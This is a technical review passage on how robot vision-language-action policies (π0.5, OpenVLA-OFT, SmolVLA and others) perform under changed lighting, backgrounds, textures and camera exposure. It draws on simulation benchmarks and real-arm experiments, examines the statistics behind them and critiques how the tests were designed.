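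The scores of all ten models rose in the light and background columns, some by a lot, although removing easy variants should have lowered them. Under new light, NORA's score rose from 31.0 to 45.7 percent and WorldVLA's from 29.4 to 43.7. Fei and colleagues do not explain this. The likely cause is the evening-out, which would raise the scores if the first set contained too many variants of a hard component. Nearly all later papers report scores on the 10,030 variants, so the final table is the right one for comparing a new model with the old ones.

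### What the wrist camera explains

When the lighting changed, the five models with a wrist camera lost between 6 and 15 points, while the five without one lost between 27 and 72. Fei and colleagues attribute the difference to the wrist view, which they believe provides close-up geometry that stays stable under different lighting.

LIBERO-Plus tested this explanation by replacing camera images with black frames. With all cameras black, success fell almost to zero. With only the third-person view black, three models still completed 43.6, 43.0 and 67.3 percent of rollouts, so the wrist image alone carries enough information for many of the tasks. The test does not show whether that image is stable under new light, and the simulator changes the light for both cameras at once. When Yang and colleagues ran their diffusion policy on the lighting variants, the image points that its encoder tracks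 moved further in the wrist view than in the third-person view. Their encoder is much smaller than a VLA's, but the result is the opposite of what the explanation assumes.

The comparison between OpenVLA-OFT and its version without a wrist camera is better evidence. Under new light, the standard version succeeded 85.8 percent of the time and the version without the camera 68.2 percent. With new backgrounds, the rates were 92.4 and 92.5 percent. In this model, the wrist camera reduces the drop in success rate from new light by about 16 points and makes no difference to the drop from new textures.

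Yet across all ten models, those without a wrist camera also lost far more to new backgrounds, an average of 34 points against 12 for those with one. The matched pair provides no evidence that the camera caused this gap. Other differences between the models, such as the breadth of their training data, must account for much of it. They presumably also contribute to the gap under changed light, which is 38 points between the two groups but only 16 within the matched pair.

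Even the 16 points come mostly from one place. The supplement to the 2026 conference version of *LIBERO-Plus* lists success by suite on the final set of variants:

| New light, by suite | With wrist camera | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.3 | 88.4 |
| Object | 73.7 | 85.9 |
| Goal | 93.9 | 85.3 |
| Long | 89.4 | 46.0 |

In the Object suite, the model did better without the wrist camera. Outside the Long suite, the two versions differ by about 2 points overall. The version without a wrist camera completed 90.7 percent of the Long tasks with new backgrounds, so those tasks were not too hard for it in general. It does badly on them under new light, for reasons that are unclear, and a second camera helps there. Fei and colleagues trained this version themselves but took the standard one from its developers, so differences in training may also explain some of the pattern.

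A model can also be robust to new lighting without a wrist camera. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) compares only models that use the third-person view. It introduces DILL, a method that trains a VLA to predict features of the coming scene that do not depend on how the scene looks. DILL completed 81.6 percent of rollouts in unchanged LIBERO and between 68.4 and 70.0 percent in each of the four visual categories. Its success rate fell 12 or 13 points under new lighting, about as much as OpenVLA-OFT's did with a wrist camera. A control model that did equally well in unchanged scenes averaged 38.2 percent across the visual categories.

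### Ignoring the table, or remembering the place

OpenVLA-OFT's score fell by less than 5 points when the background changed, with or without the wrist camera. The model may have learned to find the object and ignore everything else, or it may have memorized where the object usually stands, in which case it would hardly need to distinguish the object from the table.

Fei and colleagues' layout tests make this plausible. Adding unfamiliar objects to the scene lowered success only slightly for π0, π0-FAST, RIPT-VLA, UniVLA and WorldVLA, but moving the target object lowered it sharply. They conclude that the models rely more on memorized positions than on recognizing objects. Their language tests also support this explanation. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well in the Object suite with an empty instruction as with the real one. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, success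 fell almost to zero, and the arm usually fetched the original object, for example picking up the alphabet soup when asked for the butter.

These results show that the models depend on position, but not that this is why they tolerate new textures. The models fail when all cameras are black, so they cannot be replaying a movement blindly. WorldVLA also fits the positional explanation poorly. Like the others, it ignored added objects and failed with moved ones, but it lost 65 points when the background changed.

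A direct test of the positional explanation would move the target and change the texture in the same rollout. The closest available result is for OpenVLA-OFT under combined changes. A new background removed about 12 percent of its successes when the objects were in their usual layout and about 21 percent when the layout was changed. The positional explanation predicts this difference, because an unfamiliar table will more easily mislead a policy that has to search for the object. But other pairs of changes also do more harm together than separately, so this is only weak evidence for it.

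The tolerance of new backgrounds seen in simulation did not carry over to a real arm. The supplement to LIBERO-Plus describes a cookie-picking test in which new backgrounds lowered success from 66.7 percent to 26.7 percent, averaged over three levels of severity, and to zero at the highest level. Moving the camera lowered average success no further. Every score at each level is a multiple of 20 percent, which suggests five attempts per level, so the ranking of the changes means little. Still, background changes were the easiest category in simulation and tied for the hardest on the real arm. The test did not include lighting changes.

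### One light score for four kinds of change

Fei and colleagues give each model a single light score. Neither the 2025 paper's appendix nor the conference supplement reports success separately for diffuse color, direction, specular strength and shadows, so we can't tell from the score whether moving a lamp does more harm than changing its color.

The background column has the same limitation. It combines walls with work surfaces, a distinction that mattered a great deal for RT-1.

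Sorting the existing rollouts by component would be of limited help because a single variant can change several components. The supplement gives the settings for seven examples of altered light. All seven change the diffuse light, and the three that change the direction also change the specular strength. Yang and colleagues sorted their results this way, and an ordinary diffusion policy succeeded between 39.9 and 40.6 percent of the time in every group. The rates may be similar because the components are equally hard, or because the groups contain many of the same variants.

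LIBERO-Plus illustrates how models fail under new light with a rollout in which a moved light source created shadows and the model misjudged the target's position. That fits the cube example, but a single selected rollout doesn't show how often this failure occurs. The rise in scores between the two tables is also unexplained. If evening out the components was enough to raise NORA's score by 15 points, then some kinds of lighting change must be much harder for it than others, but the scores don't show which.

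### Two changes at once

Factor World and COLOSSEUM disagree on whether the effects of separate changes compound. Fei and colleagues tested this with far more rollouts, running OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times under each change and each pair of changes.

They measure the interaction with a "compositionality gap". For two changes, let s(a, b) be the success rate, where a is 1 if the first change is present and 0 if not, and b does the same for the second. The share of all successes that falls in one of the four conditions is

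p(a, b) = s(a, b) / [s(0,0) + s(0,1) + s(1,0) + s(1,1)]

and the gap is

Δ = p(1,1) − [p(1,0) + p(1,1)] × [p(0,1) + p(1,1)]

The two brackets are the shares of successes in which the first and second changes, respectively, were present. Δ is zero if each change removes the same fraction of successes whether or not the other is present, and negative if the two together remove more successes than their separate effects would predict.

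OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 82.1 percent of the time with new light, 85.8 percent with new backgrounds and 67.1 percent with both. If the unchanged rate is 97.1 percent, as in the first table, Δ is about −0.005. Δ compares shares of successes, not success rates, so a value this close to zero doesn't mean the interaction is negligible. If the two changes had acted independently, the success rate with both would have been 82.1 × 85.8 / 97.1, or 72.5 percent, about 5 points higher than the actual rate.

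The same calculation for other pairs gives larger differences:

| Changes | Worse of the two alone | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light and background | 82.1 | 72.5 | 67.1 |
| Light and image noise | 71.5 | 60.5 | 54.0 |
| Light and moved camera | 57.3 | 48.4 | 39.7 |
| Background and image noise | 71.5 | 63.1 | 51.1 |
| Background and moved camera | 57.3 | 50.6 | 37.7 |

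Using a significance test, Fei and colleagues found clear interactions in the last four pairs but not in the first, light and background (p = 0.12). Their test uses only the number of successes. With failures included, the 5-point shortfall for light and background is more than three times its standard error, so it is probably real too.

Adding a new background to new light removed another 18 percent of the successes, so Factor World's conclusion that most changes do not compound does not hold, at least for this model. New textures also matter more than their small individual effect suggests, because they do the most extra damage when the camera has moved or the image is noisy. Attention maps in the supplement offer a possible reason. In the example shown, the model's attention spread out when the background changed, and it missed the target drawer entirely when noise was added.

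### Training on varied scenes

Changing the lighting or background texture doesn't change the physics, so a recorded movement remains correct in the altered scene. Fei and colleagues therefore produced training data by replaying LIBERO's existing demonstrations in new scenes and keeping the ones that succeeded, more than 20,000 in all. Up to 4,000 had new lighting and another 4,000 had new background textures, none of which appear in the test. They then trained OpenVLA-OFT further on the whole collection.

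The gains over the version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all suites together were modest for light and background. The success rate rose from 92.7 to 94.9 percent under new light and from 91.0 to 93.9 percent with new backgrounds, but from 55.6 to 92.8 percent with a moved camera.

The two appearance categories had little room for improvement. The older version completed 97.6 percent of rollouts in unchanged scenes, and the extra training closed a little under half of the gap to that rate in each category. Nearly all of the improvement under new light came from the Goal suite, where success rose from 87.8 to 96.8 percent. In the Long suite, the weakest of the four, it rose only from 82.1 to 83.2 percent. The same generator produced the training and test lights, so the experiment shows that training with this family of lights helps somewhat, but it did not test kinds of light that the generator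 does not produce.

### Scores and objections in 2026

Newer models have all but exhausted the light category. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *OA-WAM*, collected recent results from models that had trained only on standard LIBERO demonstrations for these tasks (success in percent):

| Model | Unchanged | New light | New background |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 96.9 | 94.6 |
| OA-WAM | 99.0 | 96.6 | 98.4 |
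| Cosmos Policy | 98.5 | 96.5 | 88.9 |
| InternVLA-A1.5 | 98.9 | 96.4 | 98.2 |
| LingBot-VA | 98.5 | 82.3 | 53.1 |
| Fast-WAM | 97.6 | 78.2 | 53.7 |

The top four light scores are effectively tied. With 1,142 lighting variants, chance alone can shift a score near 96 percent by about a point in either direction. In Liu and colleagues' own rerun, π0.5 scored 95.9 percent. π0.5 does as well under LIBERO-Plus's new lights as in unchanged scenes.

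The models still differ in their background scores. Every model in this table except π0.5 is a world action model, which learns to predict what will happen in the scene along with the robot's actions. LingBot-VA and Fast-WAM succeed in nearly every rollout in unchanged scenes but in barely half of those with new backgrounds. OA-WAM, which gives each object a fixed identity at the start of a rollout and uses it to look up the object's current state, loses less than a point when the background changes. Predicting the future is evidently not enough by itself to make a model sensitive to textures or to protect it from them.

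High scores in these columns do not prove that changes in light and texture are easy to handle. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that another recent model, ABot-M0, succeeds 94.9 percent of the time under new light and 94.1 percent with new backgrounds, compared with 65.7 percent with a moved camera, and warns that the categories differ in difficulty and composition. The benchmark may have changed the lighting less, in ways that matter to the task, than it changed the camera.

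*Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts*, which introduced the benchmark LIBERO-Gen in 2026, objects more broadly that current tests often reward memorization. It argues that high-scoring models do not react to changes in meaning that should alter their behavior, yet break down under trivial changes in the surroundings. It also criticizes choosing test changes by intuition. LIBERO-Gen instead specifies in advance how its test scenes are distributed relative to the training scenes, and has three levels: scenes from the same distribution, new combinations of familiar elements, and new domains. The best model, π0.5, reached 64.0 percent on new spatial combinations and 21.2 percent on new task combinations. *LIBERO-X*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, similarly argues that existing protocols capture complex shifts poorly, and also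 proposes a test with graded levels.

The LIBERO-Gen scores for new combinations do not contradict π0.5's 96.9 percent success rate under LIBERO-Plus's lights, because they do not measure the effects of light or texture. But the objection to intuitive test design does apply to that success rate. Fei and colleagues drew their lights and textures from ranges and collections they put together themselves, and they do not state how these relate to the lights and surfaces of real rooms. The success rate covers only that sample, in a simulator, with an object whose color never changes.

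## Broadly pretrained policies: RoboLab's simulated scenes and tests on real arms

LIBERO-Plus tests models on altered scenes from the simulator in which they learned their tasks. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a simulator that was new to all of its policies, which had been trained on data from real robots. On two simple tasks, the best policy, π0.5, completed at least 90 percent of rollouts under every new light. It did less well on real arms, where changing the light lowered its performance by 5 to 32 percentage points, depending on the task and the lamp.

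### From real demonstrations to simulated scenes

RoboLab's main benchmark has 120 tasks in which a simulated arm picks up and moves household objects. Yang and colleagues tested five models on it: π0, π0-FAST, π0.5, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, and PaliGemma, a vision-language model adapted to output actions. All five had finished their training on DROID, a large set of demonstrations recorded in many real places with one standard robot. RoboLab simulates the same robot, a Franka arm with a third-person camera and a wrist camera, by default in an office-like room with natural light. The viewpoint is therefore familiar to the policies, but the objects and rendered images are new.

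*RoboLab* describes its policies as trained exclusively on DROID, but this applies only to the last stage of training. The π models had already been trained on large public and private collections of robot data, and any tolerance they show to visual changes may come from that earlier training.

Yang and colleagues also compared the scores of four of the models with their ratings on RoboArena, a benchmark that uses real arms, and found the same order. Four models would fall into the same order by chance only one time in 24, so the simulator probably predicts which policy is better overall. The comparison did not cover how the policies react to light.

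### Which scene parameters go with success

RoboLab includes a method for estimating which properties of a scene go with success. The usual question is how often a policy succeeds when the camera is, say, 5 cm out of place. This method asks where the camera tended to be in the rollouts that succeeded:

1. Move the cameras by random amounts, run the policy, and record each displacement and outcome.
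2. Train a neural network to estimate the distribution of displacements that goes with each outcome.
3. Draw 5,000 samples from the distribution for success.
4. Reweight the samples, so that displacements the experiment happened to try more often do not count for more.

The result follows from Bayes' rule:

p(θ | success) ∝ P(success | θ) × p(θ)

Here θ is the displacement, and p(θ), its assumed distribution before the test, is uniform, so the resulting curve has the same shape as a plot of success rate against displacement. If a policy succeeds 90 percent of the time with the camera in place and 30 percent with it far off, the curve is three times as high at zero as it is far from zero. A narrow peak at zero means that the policy needs the camera in its usual place. A flat curve means that the position makes no difference, but it doesn't show how good the policy is, because success rates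 of 90 percent everywhere and 9 percent everywhere produce the same flat line.

For every policy, the wrist-camera curve peaked sharply at zero. The policies tolerated a moved third-person camera better. π0.5 completed 60 percent of rollouts with the wrist camera moved and 85 percent with the third-person camera moved.

The method can also handle settings such as light level or table material, but Yang and colleagues applied it only to the positions of cameras and objects. They report only success rates for light and texture.

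### Light and texture on two banana tasks

In the appearance tests, the robot had to put a banana in a bowl, or a banana and a cube. Yang and colleagues shifted the color temperature of the light, added a strong directional light whose shadows moved with the arm, and varied the intensity over a 500-fold range. They also tried 10 backgrounds and 4 table textures. They left out PaliGemma, which hardly ever succeeded, and reported these success rates for the π models, in percent:

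| Change | π0.5 | π0-FAST | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light color | 96.7 | 93.3 | 6.7 |
| Strong shadows | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| Dim light | 90 | 70 | 70 |
| Overexposed | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| New background | 85 | 70 | 25 |
| New table texture | 87.5 | 60 | 22.5 |
| Third-person camera moved | 85 | 45 | 50 |
| Wrist camera moved | 60 | 25 | 10 |

*RoboLab* summarizes the lighting results as 90 to 100 percent success, but only π0.5 stayed in that range. π0-FAST fell to 70 percent in dim light, and π0 failed almost every time except in dim light.

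The summary also gives a loss of less than 5 percent for new backgrounds and table textures, but the results table has no row for unchanged scenes to use as a baseline. π0.5 succeeded in 85 percent of rollouts with new backgrounds, so a loss of less than 5 points would mean it succeeded less than 90 percent of the time in unchanged scenes. Yet it completed 95 percent of rollouts with the objects moved by up to 20 cm and 100 percent under strong shadows, so the true loss may well be 10 points or more.

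The results are percentages without rollout counts, but they are consistent with 30 rollouts per model for light color, 10 for each of the other lighting conditions, 20 for backgrounds and 40 for table textures. If those counts are right, π0.5's perfect score under strong shadows comes from 10 attempts, and its true success rate could be as low as 69 percent.

Even at that lower limit, this result is very different from the real-arm test with the pear and the nut, where a small policy never succeeded under a strong side light, so shadows from a directional light do not make every policy fail.

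The 500-fold range is harder to interpret because it describes the intensity of the light, not the brightness of the image. If the virtual camera's exposure is fixed and the normal light lies at the geometric middle of the range, the light rises and falls about 22-fold from normal. At 22 times the normal light, every surface that used to register above 5 percent of the sensor's maximum would clip to white, leaving most of the picture blank. π0.5 could hardly have found the banana every time in such images, so the images probably varied much less than the lamp settings. Renderers usually apply tone mapping, which compresses a wide range of brightness to fit in an image file, and some also adjust exposure automatically. Yang and colleagues mention neither in their account of the lighting test, so the result does not show that π0.5 tolerates a 500-fold change in the brightness of its images.

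The two banana tasks were also unusually easy. On the full benchmark, π0.5 succeeded in 28.0 percent of rollouts, π0-FAST in 15.5 percent and π0 in 5.0 percent. Even on the tasks rated simple, π0.5 reached only 29.7 percent. Other systems have since surpassed these scores. In early December 2026, an agent built around a language model led NVIDIA's leaderboard for the benchmark with 86.0 percent, and the best VLA scored 49.2 percent. However, the leaderboard does not rank policies by how well they tolerate changes in lighting.

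On an easy task, new lighting could shift a policy's aim without lowering its success rate. A gripper that closes a centimeter away from the middle of a banana, for example, will still lift it. Other changes did make these tasks harder, however. Moving the wrist camera, or moving the objects by up to 30 cm, lowered π0.5's success rate to about 60 percent. The lighting changes hurt this model's performance less than either.

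### A doll, a box and a patterned tablecloth

In *CLAP*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four VLAs on 200 demonstrations of one task and tested them on a real two-arm robot with a head camera and two wrist cameras. The robot had to put a doll in a box and close the lid. The researchers then covered the table with a patterned cloth, changed the intensity and color temperature of the light, or added unfamiliar objects.

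CLAP, the researchers' own model, learns a vocabulary of short movements from robot recordings and then matches videos of people to that vocabulary. A separate set of codes captures visual changes unrelated to the movement, such as a shifting background. UniVLA, one of the models CLAP was compared with, learns its abstract actions by predicting how the scene will look.

The table gives two success rates for each condition, in percent: first for getting the doll into the box, then for closing the lid.

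| Model | Unchanged | Patterned cloth | New light | New objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 80 / 60 | 70 / 50 | 60 / 40 | 60 / 50 |
| π0.5 | 80 / 60 | 80 / 60 | 80 / 50 | 70 / 60 |
| UniVLA | 70 / 30 | 60 / 20 | 50 / 10 | 50 / 20 |
| CLAP | 90 / 70 | 80 / 70 | 70 / 70 | 80 / 70 |

Zhang and colleagues report average success rates of 70.0 percent for CLAP, 56.7 for π0.5, 46.7 for π0 and 16.7 for UniVLA. These averages cover only closing the lid, and one of the three conditions they include is the new objects. They also depend on how well each model performed before anything changed. UniVLA initially closed the lid in only 30 percent of trials, so its average loss was 13 percentage points, the same as π0's. π0.5 lost 3 points and CLAP lost none.

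Each model had 10 trials in the unchanged setting, and every figure in the table is a multiple of 10, which suggests 10 trials in the other conditions as well. If so, π0.5 closed the lid in one fewer trial under new light and did no worse with the tablecloth. CLAP closed the lid equally often in every condition, but under new light it got the doll into the box in two fewer trials. Zhang and colleagues credit CLAP's training method for its stability and large-scale pretraining for π0.5's. Differences of one or two trials are too small to confirm either explanation.

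### Blue, red, pink and green light

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested much harsher lighting changes in *Thinking VLA*. They used a programmable LED lamp to light a two-arm robot's workspace evenly in blue, red, pink, green or warm white. Their model, ThinkingVLA, builds on the π0.5 architecture. Before each movement, it writes a short description of the next step, generates an image of how the scene should look afterward, and works out in words how to get there. One comparison model, UP-VLA, also predicts images.

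The researchers fine-tuned on 50 demonstrations per task. They ran 20 trials per task in ordinary light and 25 in colored light, five for each color (success in percent):

| Task | ThinkingVLA, ordinary light | ThinkingVLA, colored light | π0.5, colored light | π0, colored light | UP-VLA, colored light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hang a cup on a rack | 90 | 68 | 40 | 20 | 28 |
| Place two cubes | 85 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
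| Spell a word with letter blocks | 90 | 48 | 32 | 16 | 12 |
| Make breakfast | 70 | 52 | 28 | 4 | 0 |
| Complete an equation with digit blocks | 90 | 68 | 56 | 40 | 0 |

In ordinary light, π0.5 scored 60 percent at making breakfast and 80 percent at completing the equation, 10 points behind ThinkingVLA on each task. Colored light lowered π0.5's scores by 32 and 24 points, respectively, and ThinkingVLA's by 18 and 22.

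Lu and colleagues say performance fell on the letter and digit blocks because the robot has to recognize them and colored light changes how they look. The 42-point loss on the letter blocks fits this explanation, as does the loss of only 5 points on the task with cubes, which differ in shape. The digit blocks fit it less well, because their task lost no more than the cup task, whose demonstrations had included cups of several colors.

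The success rates also combine the five colors, although warm white is far closer to ordinary room light than pure blue is. π0 hung the cup in 5 of 25 trials, and 5 of the 25 used warm white light. It may have succeeded every time under warm white and never under the other colors, or occasionally under each. These two cases would have very different implications for a robot in an ordinary home.

Lu and colleagues suggest that ThinkingVLA did better because its image generator, which they trained with augmentation, gives the rest of the model a picture less affected by the lamp. They did not test this by switching off the image generator under colored light. UP-VLA also generates images and did worst of all, but it was already weak at the longer tasks, scoring 30 and 20 percent in ordinary light.

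### Folding clothes and stacking plates

Qing, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *PF-RL*, changed the object, the background and the light separately, with 20 rollouts for each. Their method takes π0.5, fine-tunes it on 100 or 200 demonstrations per task, and then improves it with reinforcement learning on the robot itself. A small added network estimates how close each camera image is to the finished task, and training gives more weight to movements that bring the task closer to completion. Evo-RL is a competing reinforcement learning system. On two of the tasks, the success rates were as follows, in percent:

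| Task | Model | Unchanged | New object | New background | New light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold clothes | π0.5 | 75 | 65 | 70 | 55 |
| Fold clothes | Evo-RL | 90 | 70 | 80 | 65 |
| Fold clothes | PF-RL | 95 | 90 | 90 | 85 |
| Stack plates | π0.5 | 70 | 65 | 55 | 65 |
| Stack plates | Evo-RL | 90 | 85 | 80 | 85 |
| Stack plates | PF-RL | 95 | 95 | 90 | 90 |

New lighting was the most harmful change for π0.5 when it folded clothes, and a new background was the most harmful when it stacked plates. A plausible reason is that folds in cloth are visible mainly through their shading, which depends on the light, while plates stand out by their outline against the table. But the 15-point difference between light and background on the clothes task amounts to only three rollouts (5 points each), so it could easily be chance.

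PF-RL lost only 5 or 10 points when the light or background changed, although Qing and colleagues had not trained it on any of these changes. A high success rate in familiar conditions doesn't guarantee such small losses. Evo-RL succeeded at folding clothes almost as often as PF-RL in the unchanged scene, but lost 25 points under new light.

### How much breadth explains

The evidence for broad pretraining comes mainly from comparing π0.5 with its predecessor, π0. π0.5 learned from a wider mixture of data, and it did better under new light in all three experiments that tested both models. The doll task gives the fairest comparison because of the models' starting success rates. Under the original light, π0.5 got the doll into the box in 80 percent of trials and π0 in 60 percent, and neither rate changed under new light.

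RoboLab's results complicate this account. All three π models were trained on DROID, which covers many rooms, but π0 never succeeded in overexposed scenes, while π0-FAST always did. These two models differ mainly in how they output actions, so the breadth of their training data probably doesn't explain the gap. π0 also isn't always this sensitive to lighting. It lost only about 15 points under new lighting on LIBERO-Plus after fine-tuning in that simulator.

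Fine-tuning on a single scene could explain why π0.5 did worse on real arms than in RoboLab. DROID contains about 76,000 demonstrations from many places, while the real-arm tests used 50 to 200 per task from one setup. Such narrow training may wear away what a model learned earlier. Zhang and colleagues found a hint of this with unfamiliar objects. They add a penalty to CLAP's training loss when its predictions drift from those of a frozen earlier version:

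total loss = action error + α × drift

CLAP succeeded with 70 percent of unfamiliar objects when fine-tuned with the penalty and 60 percent with ordinary fine-tuning, a difference of only about two trials in 20. Its success rate with familiar objects was 85 percent either way. The experiment did not test changes in lighting.

The kind of light probably matters more than either of these. The doll test changed intensity and color temperature, much as RoboLab did, and π0.5 lost at most about one trial in ten despite fine-tuning on a single setup. Its largest losses came under saturated blue, red, pink and green lamps, which go far beyond a shift in color temperature. Those tests also used longer tasks, and a policy that must complete three steps in a row has more chances to fail than one that puts a banana in a bowl. Broad pretraining probably helps, but the high scores in RoboLab are also due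 in good part to mild images and easy tasks.

A direct test would compare two copies of one model, with and without broad pretraining, under the same lamps. Lu and colleagues trained a version of ThinkingVLA without the stage in which it learns actions from 25 robot datasets, but they did not test this version under the colored lamps. In ordinary light, it scored 5 points lower than the full model at hanging the cup and 50 points lower at completing the equation.

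## A room made 11 times darker and the camera's automatic exposure

Lighting tests on real arms usually describe the lamps but not how much the robot's images changed. Cowling measured both the room's light and the change in the images. Four policies succeeded in 20 of 40 rollouts in normal light and 19 of 40 when the room was 11.5 times darker. The recorded video suggests that the darkness had little effect because the cameras brightened their images automatically, so the policies never received dark ones.

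### Four policies, eighty rollouts

Cowling used an SO-101, a low-cost arm, with one USB camera in front of it and another on its wrist. All four policies learned from the same 50 green-ball demonstrations, but their visual encoders differed widely in pretraining. Diffusion Policy used a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, and ACT used the same network pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. π0.5 and SmolVLA, a VLA with only about half a billion parameters, started from their pretrained versions.

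On the first day, with the room lights on, the workspace averaged 519 lux. The next morning Cowling switched off every lamp and partly blocked the windows, which left 45 lux. Each policy had ten rollouts per day, one from each of ten fixed ball positions.

| Policy | About 520 lux | About 45 lux | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 5/10 | 4/10 | −10 (−45 to +29) |
| SmolVLA | 2/10 | 1/10 | −10 (−42 to +24) |
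| Diffusion Policy | 6/10 | 7/10 | +10 (−28 to +45) |
| π0.5 | 7/10 | 7/10 | 0 (−36 to +36) |
| All four | 20/40 | 19/40 | −2.5 (−23 to +19) |

The intervals for single policies are too wide to be very useful, and SmolVLA succeeded only twice in the brighter room, so its count could fall by at most two. From the more informative pooled result, Cowling estimates a probability of about 2 percent that the darker room lowered average success by 20 points or more, and 19 percent that it lowered it by 10 points or more.

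### How the cameras made up for the missing light

On a scale from 0 to 255, the mean brightness of the front camera's images fell from 161.3 to 155.9, or 3 percent. The wrist camera's fell from 161.6 to 130.4, or 19 percent. These are gamma-encoded values, so they understate the loss of light. With a gamma of 2.2, the remaining share of the light is

front camera: (155.9 / 161.3)^2.2 ≈ 0.93

wrist camera: (130.4 / 161.6)^2.2 ≈ 0.62

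The two cameras' images were therefore as dark as if the light had fallen by 7 and 38 percent, although the lux readings at the cameras had fallen more than tenfold. Without compensation, the front camera's mean brightness would have dropped to about 55.

Both cameras used automatic exposure and white balance. With automatic exposure, a camera measures the brightness of its image and adjusts the shutter time or gain to bring that brightness back to a target. If the room with the white cube becomes 11.5 times darker, the lit faces fall from 0.91 to 0.08 and the shadow from 0.20 to 0.017, and an exposure 11.5 times as high restores both. Automatic white balance similarly corrects a tint shared by all the light in the room.

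Neither function can undo a shadow or a highlight. Restoring a cube face that a moved lamp leaves at 0.20 would take 4.5 times the exposure, which would clip the surfaces still at 0.91 to white. A strong highlight can also darken the rest of the image, because it raises the average brightness and the camera may reduce the exposure in response. In Cowling's normal light, the wrist camera recorded a bright reflection on the floor that automatic exposure did not remove. The reflection was absent from both the training images and the low-light images.

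The colors in normal light also differed from those in the training recordings, even though the lux level was the same. The front camera's images had an average saturation of 0.110 in the training recordings, 0.103 in low light and 0.162 in normal light. The normal-light images were also warmer. The low-light images were therefore closer to the training colors, which a lux meter could not have shown because it measures only the amount of light.

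If the warmer colors lowered the policies' success rate in normal light, the harm from the darker room was greater than the 2.5-point difference between the two days. The low-light condition also changed the source and direction of the light, because daylight from the windows replaced the lamps.

### Locked and deliberately wrong exposure

Cowling did not repeat the test with locked exposure, so the cameras' role is inferred from their settings and the video. *E-VLA* (Zhai, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test with fixed exposure. The team trained SmolVLA on a similar arm, an SO100, with a single wrist camera whose gain and 10-millisecond exposure stayed constant. After training only at 200 lux, the policy scored 100 percent at 100 lux, 65 percent at 75, 30 percent at 40 and zero at 30. The scores give partial credit for picking up the object without placing it.

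SmolVLA lost most of its score after a fivefold drop in light, but its images were already dark at 200 lux, with an average brightness of about 60 out of 255. Below 75 lux, most of their pixels were under 20. In Cowling's room, 45 lux produced images averaging 156 and 130. Two rooms with nearly the same lux reading can therefore give a policy images of very different brightness.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RawVLA*, provide the best real-robot evidence that image processing can make this difference. They fine-tuned π0.5 on four two-arm tasks in normal light, then ran 50 trials per task in each lighting condition. With fixed camera processing, success fell from 76.5 percent to zero in low light. The images were almost black, and the arms did not start to move. With RawVLA, a small network that adjusts the processing to the scene, the same policy succeeded 66.5 percent of the time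 in low light. However, unlike ordinary automatic exposure, RawVLA also combines six frames to reduce noise and was trained on artificially darkened images.

The same researchers deliberately set the wrong exposure in LIBERO. They counted in stops, each of which doubles or halves the light. Cowling's 11.5-fold drop is about 3.5 stops. In the last column below, they darkened the image, added sensor noise and then brightened it again, much as a camera does when it raises its gain (success in percent):

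| Exposure | π0 | π0.5 | π0.5, noisy image brightened again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 92.4 | 97.1 | 97.1 |
| 3 stops darker | 90.8 | 96.4 | 96.8 |
| 4 stops darker | 90.5 | 95.8 | 83.2 |
| 5 stops darker | 78.0 | 86.1 | 9.7 |
| 6 stops darker | 47.4 | 32.3 | 0.1 |
| 2 stops brighter | 85.7 | 93.8 | not tested |
| 3 stops brighter | 52.1 | 34.5 | not tested |

Overexposure hurt performance sooner than underexposure did, presumably because clipping erases detail in the bright parts of the scene. The last column shows the limit of automatic gain, which amplifies the noise along with the picture. In a real dim room, the noise is present whether or not the camera brightens the image, so this result is not a reason to leave images dark.

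In a harsher simulated test, Liu and colleagues dimmed LIBERO's lamps by 2.5 to 4 stops, included sensor noise and kept the processing fixed. π0.5's success fell from 96.8 to 59.6 percent. This suggests that π0.5 might have struggled in Cowling's room with locked exposure, although the preceding results might suggest it would have coped.

Other models were more sensitive. WM4A-Wan, a world action model, fell from 93.8 to 31.1 percent when the image was one stop darker. Qwen3-OFT, a VLA, fell from 97.8 to 16.8 percent, but its figures look unreliable. When the researchers corrected the exposure in the raw data, it scored 96.4 percent after a cut of seven stops but only 16.4 percent after a cut of four. Lost information cannot explain why it did better after the larger cut, so some of the runs may have had a fault.

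A camera can also brighten its images by keeping the shutter open longer, which blurs anything that moves. Zhai and colleagues tested this by dimming the light and lengthening the exposure together. The score for picking and placing was 100 percent with an exposure of 100 milliseconds, 40 percent at 300 and zero at 1,000. A camera running at 30 frames per second can keep its shutter open for at most 33 milliseconds, which is shorter than any of these exposures. Cowling found no sign of added blur at 45 lux. The wrist-camera images were less sharp, but only by as much as their lower brightness would predict.

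In a still darker room, camera images contain little information for software to use. Zhai and colleagues added random darkening and blur to most of their training images, but this raised the average score across six low light levels only from 47.9 to 51.7 percent. Adding data from an event sensor, which registers changes in brightness at each pixel, raised it to 93.3 percent.

### What ten rollouts can show

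Through an operator error, Cowling ran the low-light block for Diffusion Policy twice, ten minutes apart. Both blocks ended with 7 successes in 10, which looks like good repeatability. But the two runs had the same outcome at only 6 of the 10 ball positions. If the outcomes had nothing to do with position, the expected agreement would be

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

or 5.8 positions out of 10. The matching totals were partly luck as well. Two blocks from a policy with a true success rate of 70 percent would give the same count only about one time in five.

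The usual way to express this uncertainty is a Wilson interval. For an observed success rate p in n rollouts, its two ends are

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. As *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists in a table of every possible result out of ten, 7 successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 40 to 89 percent.

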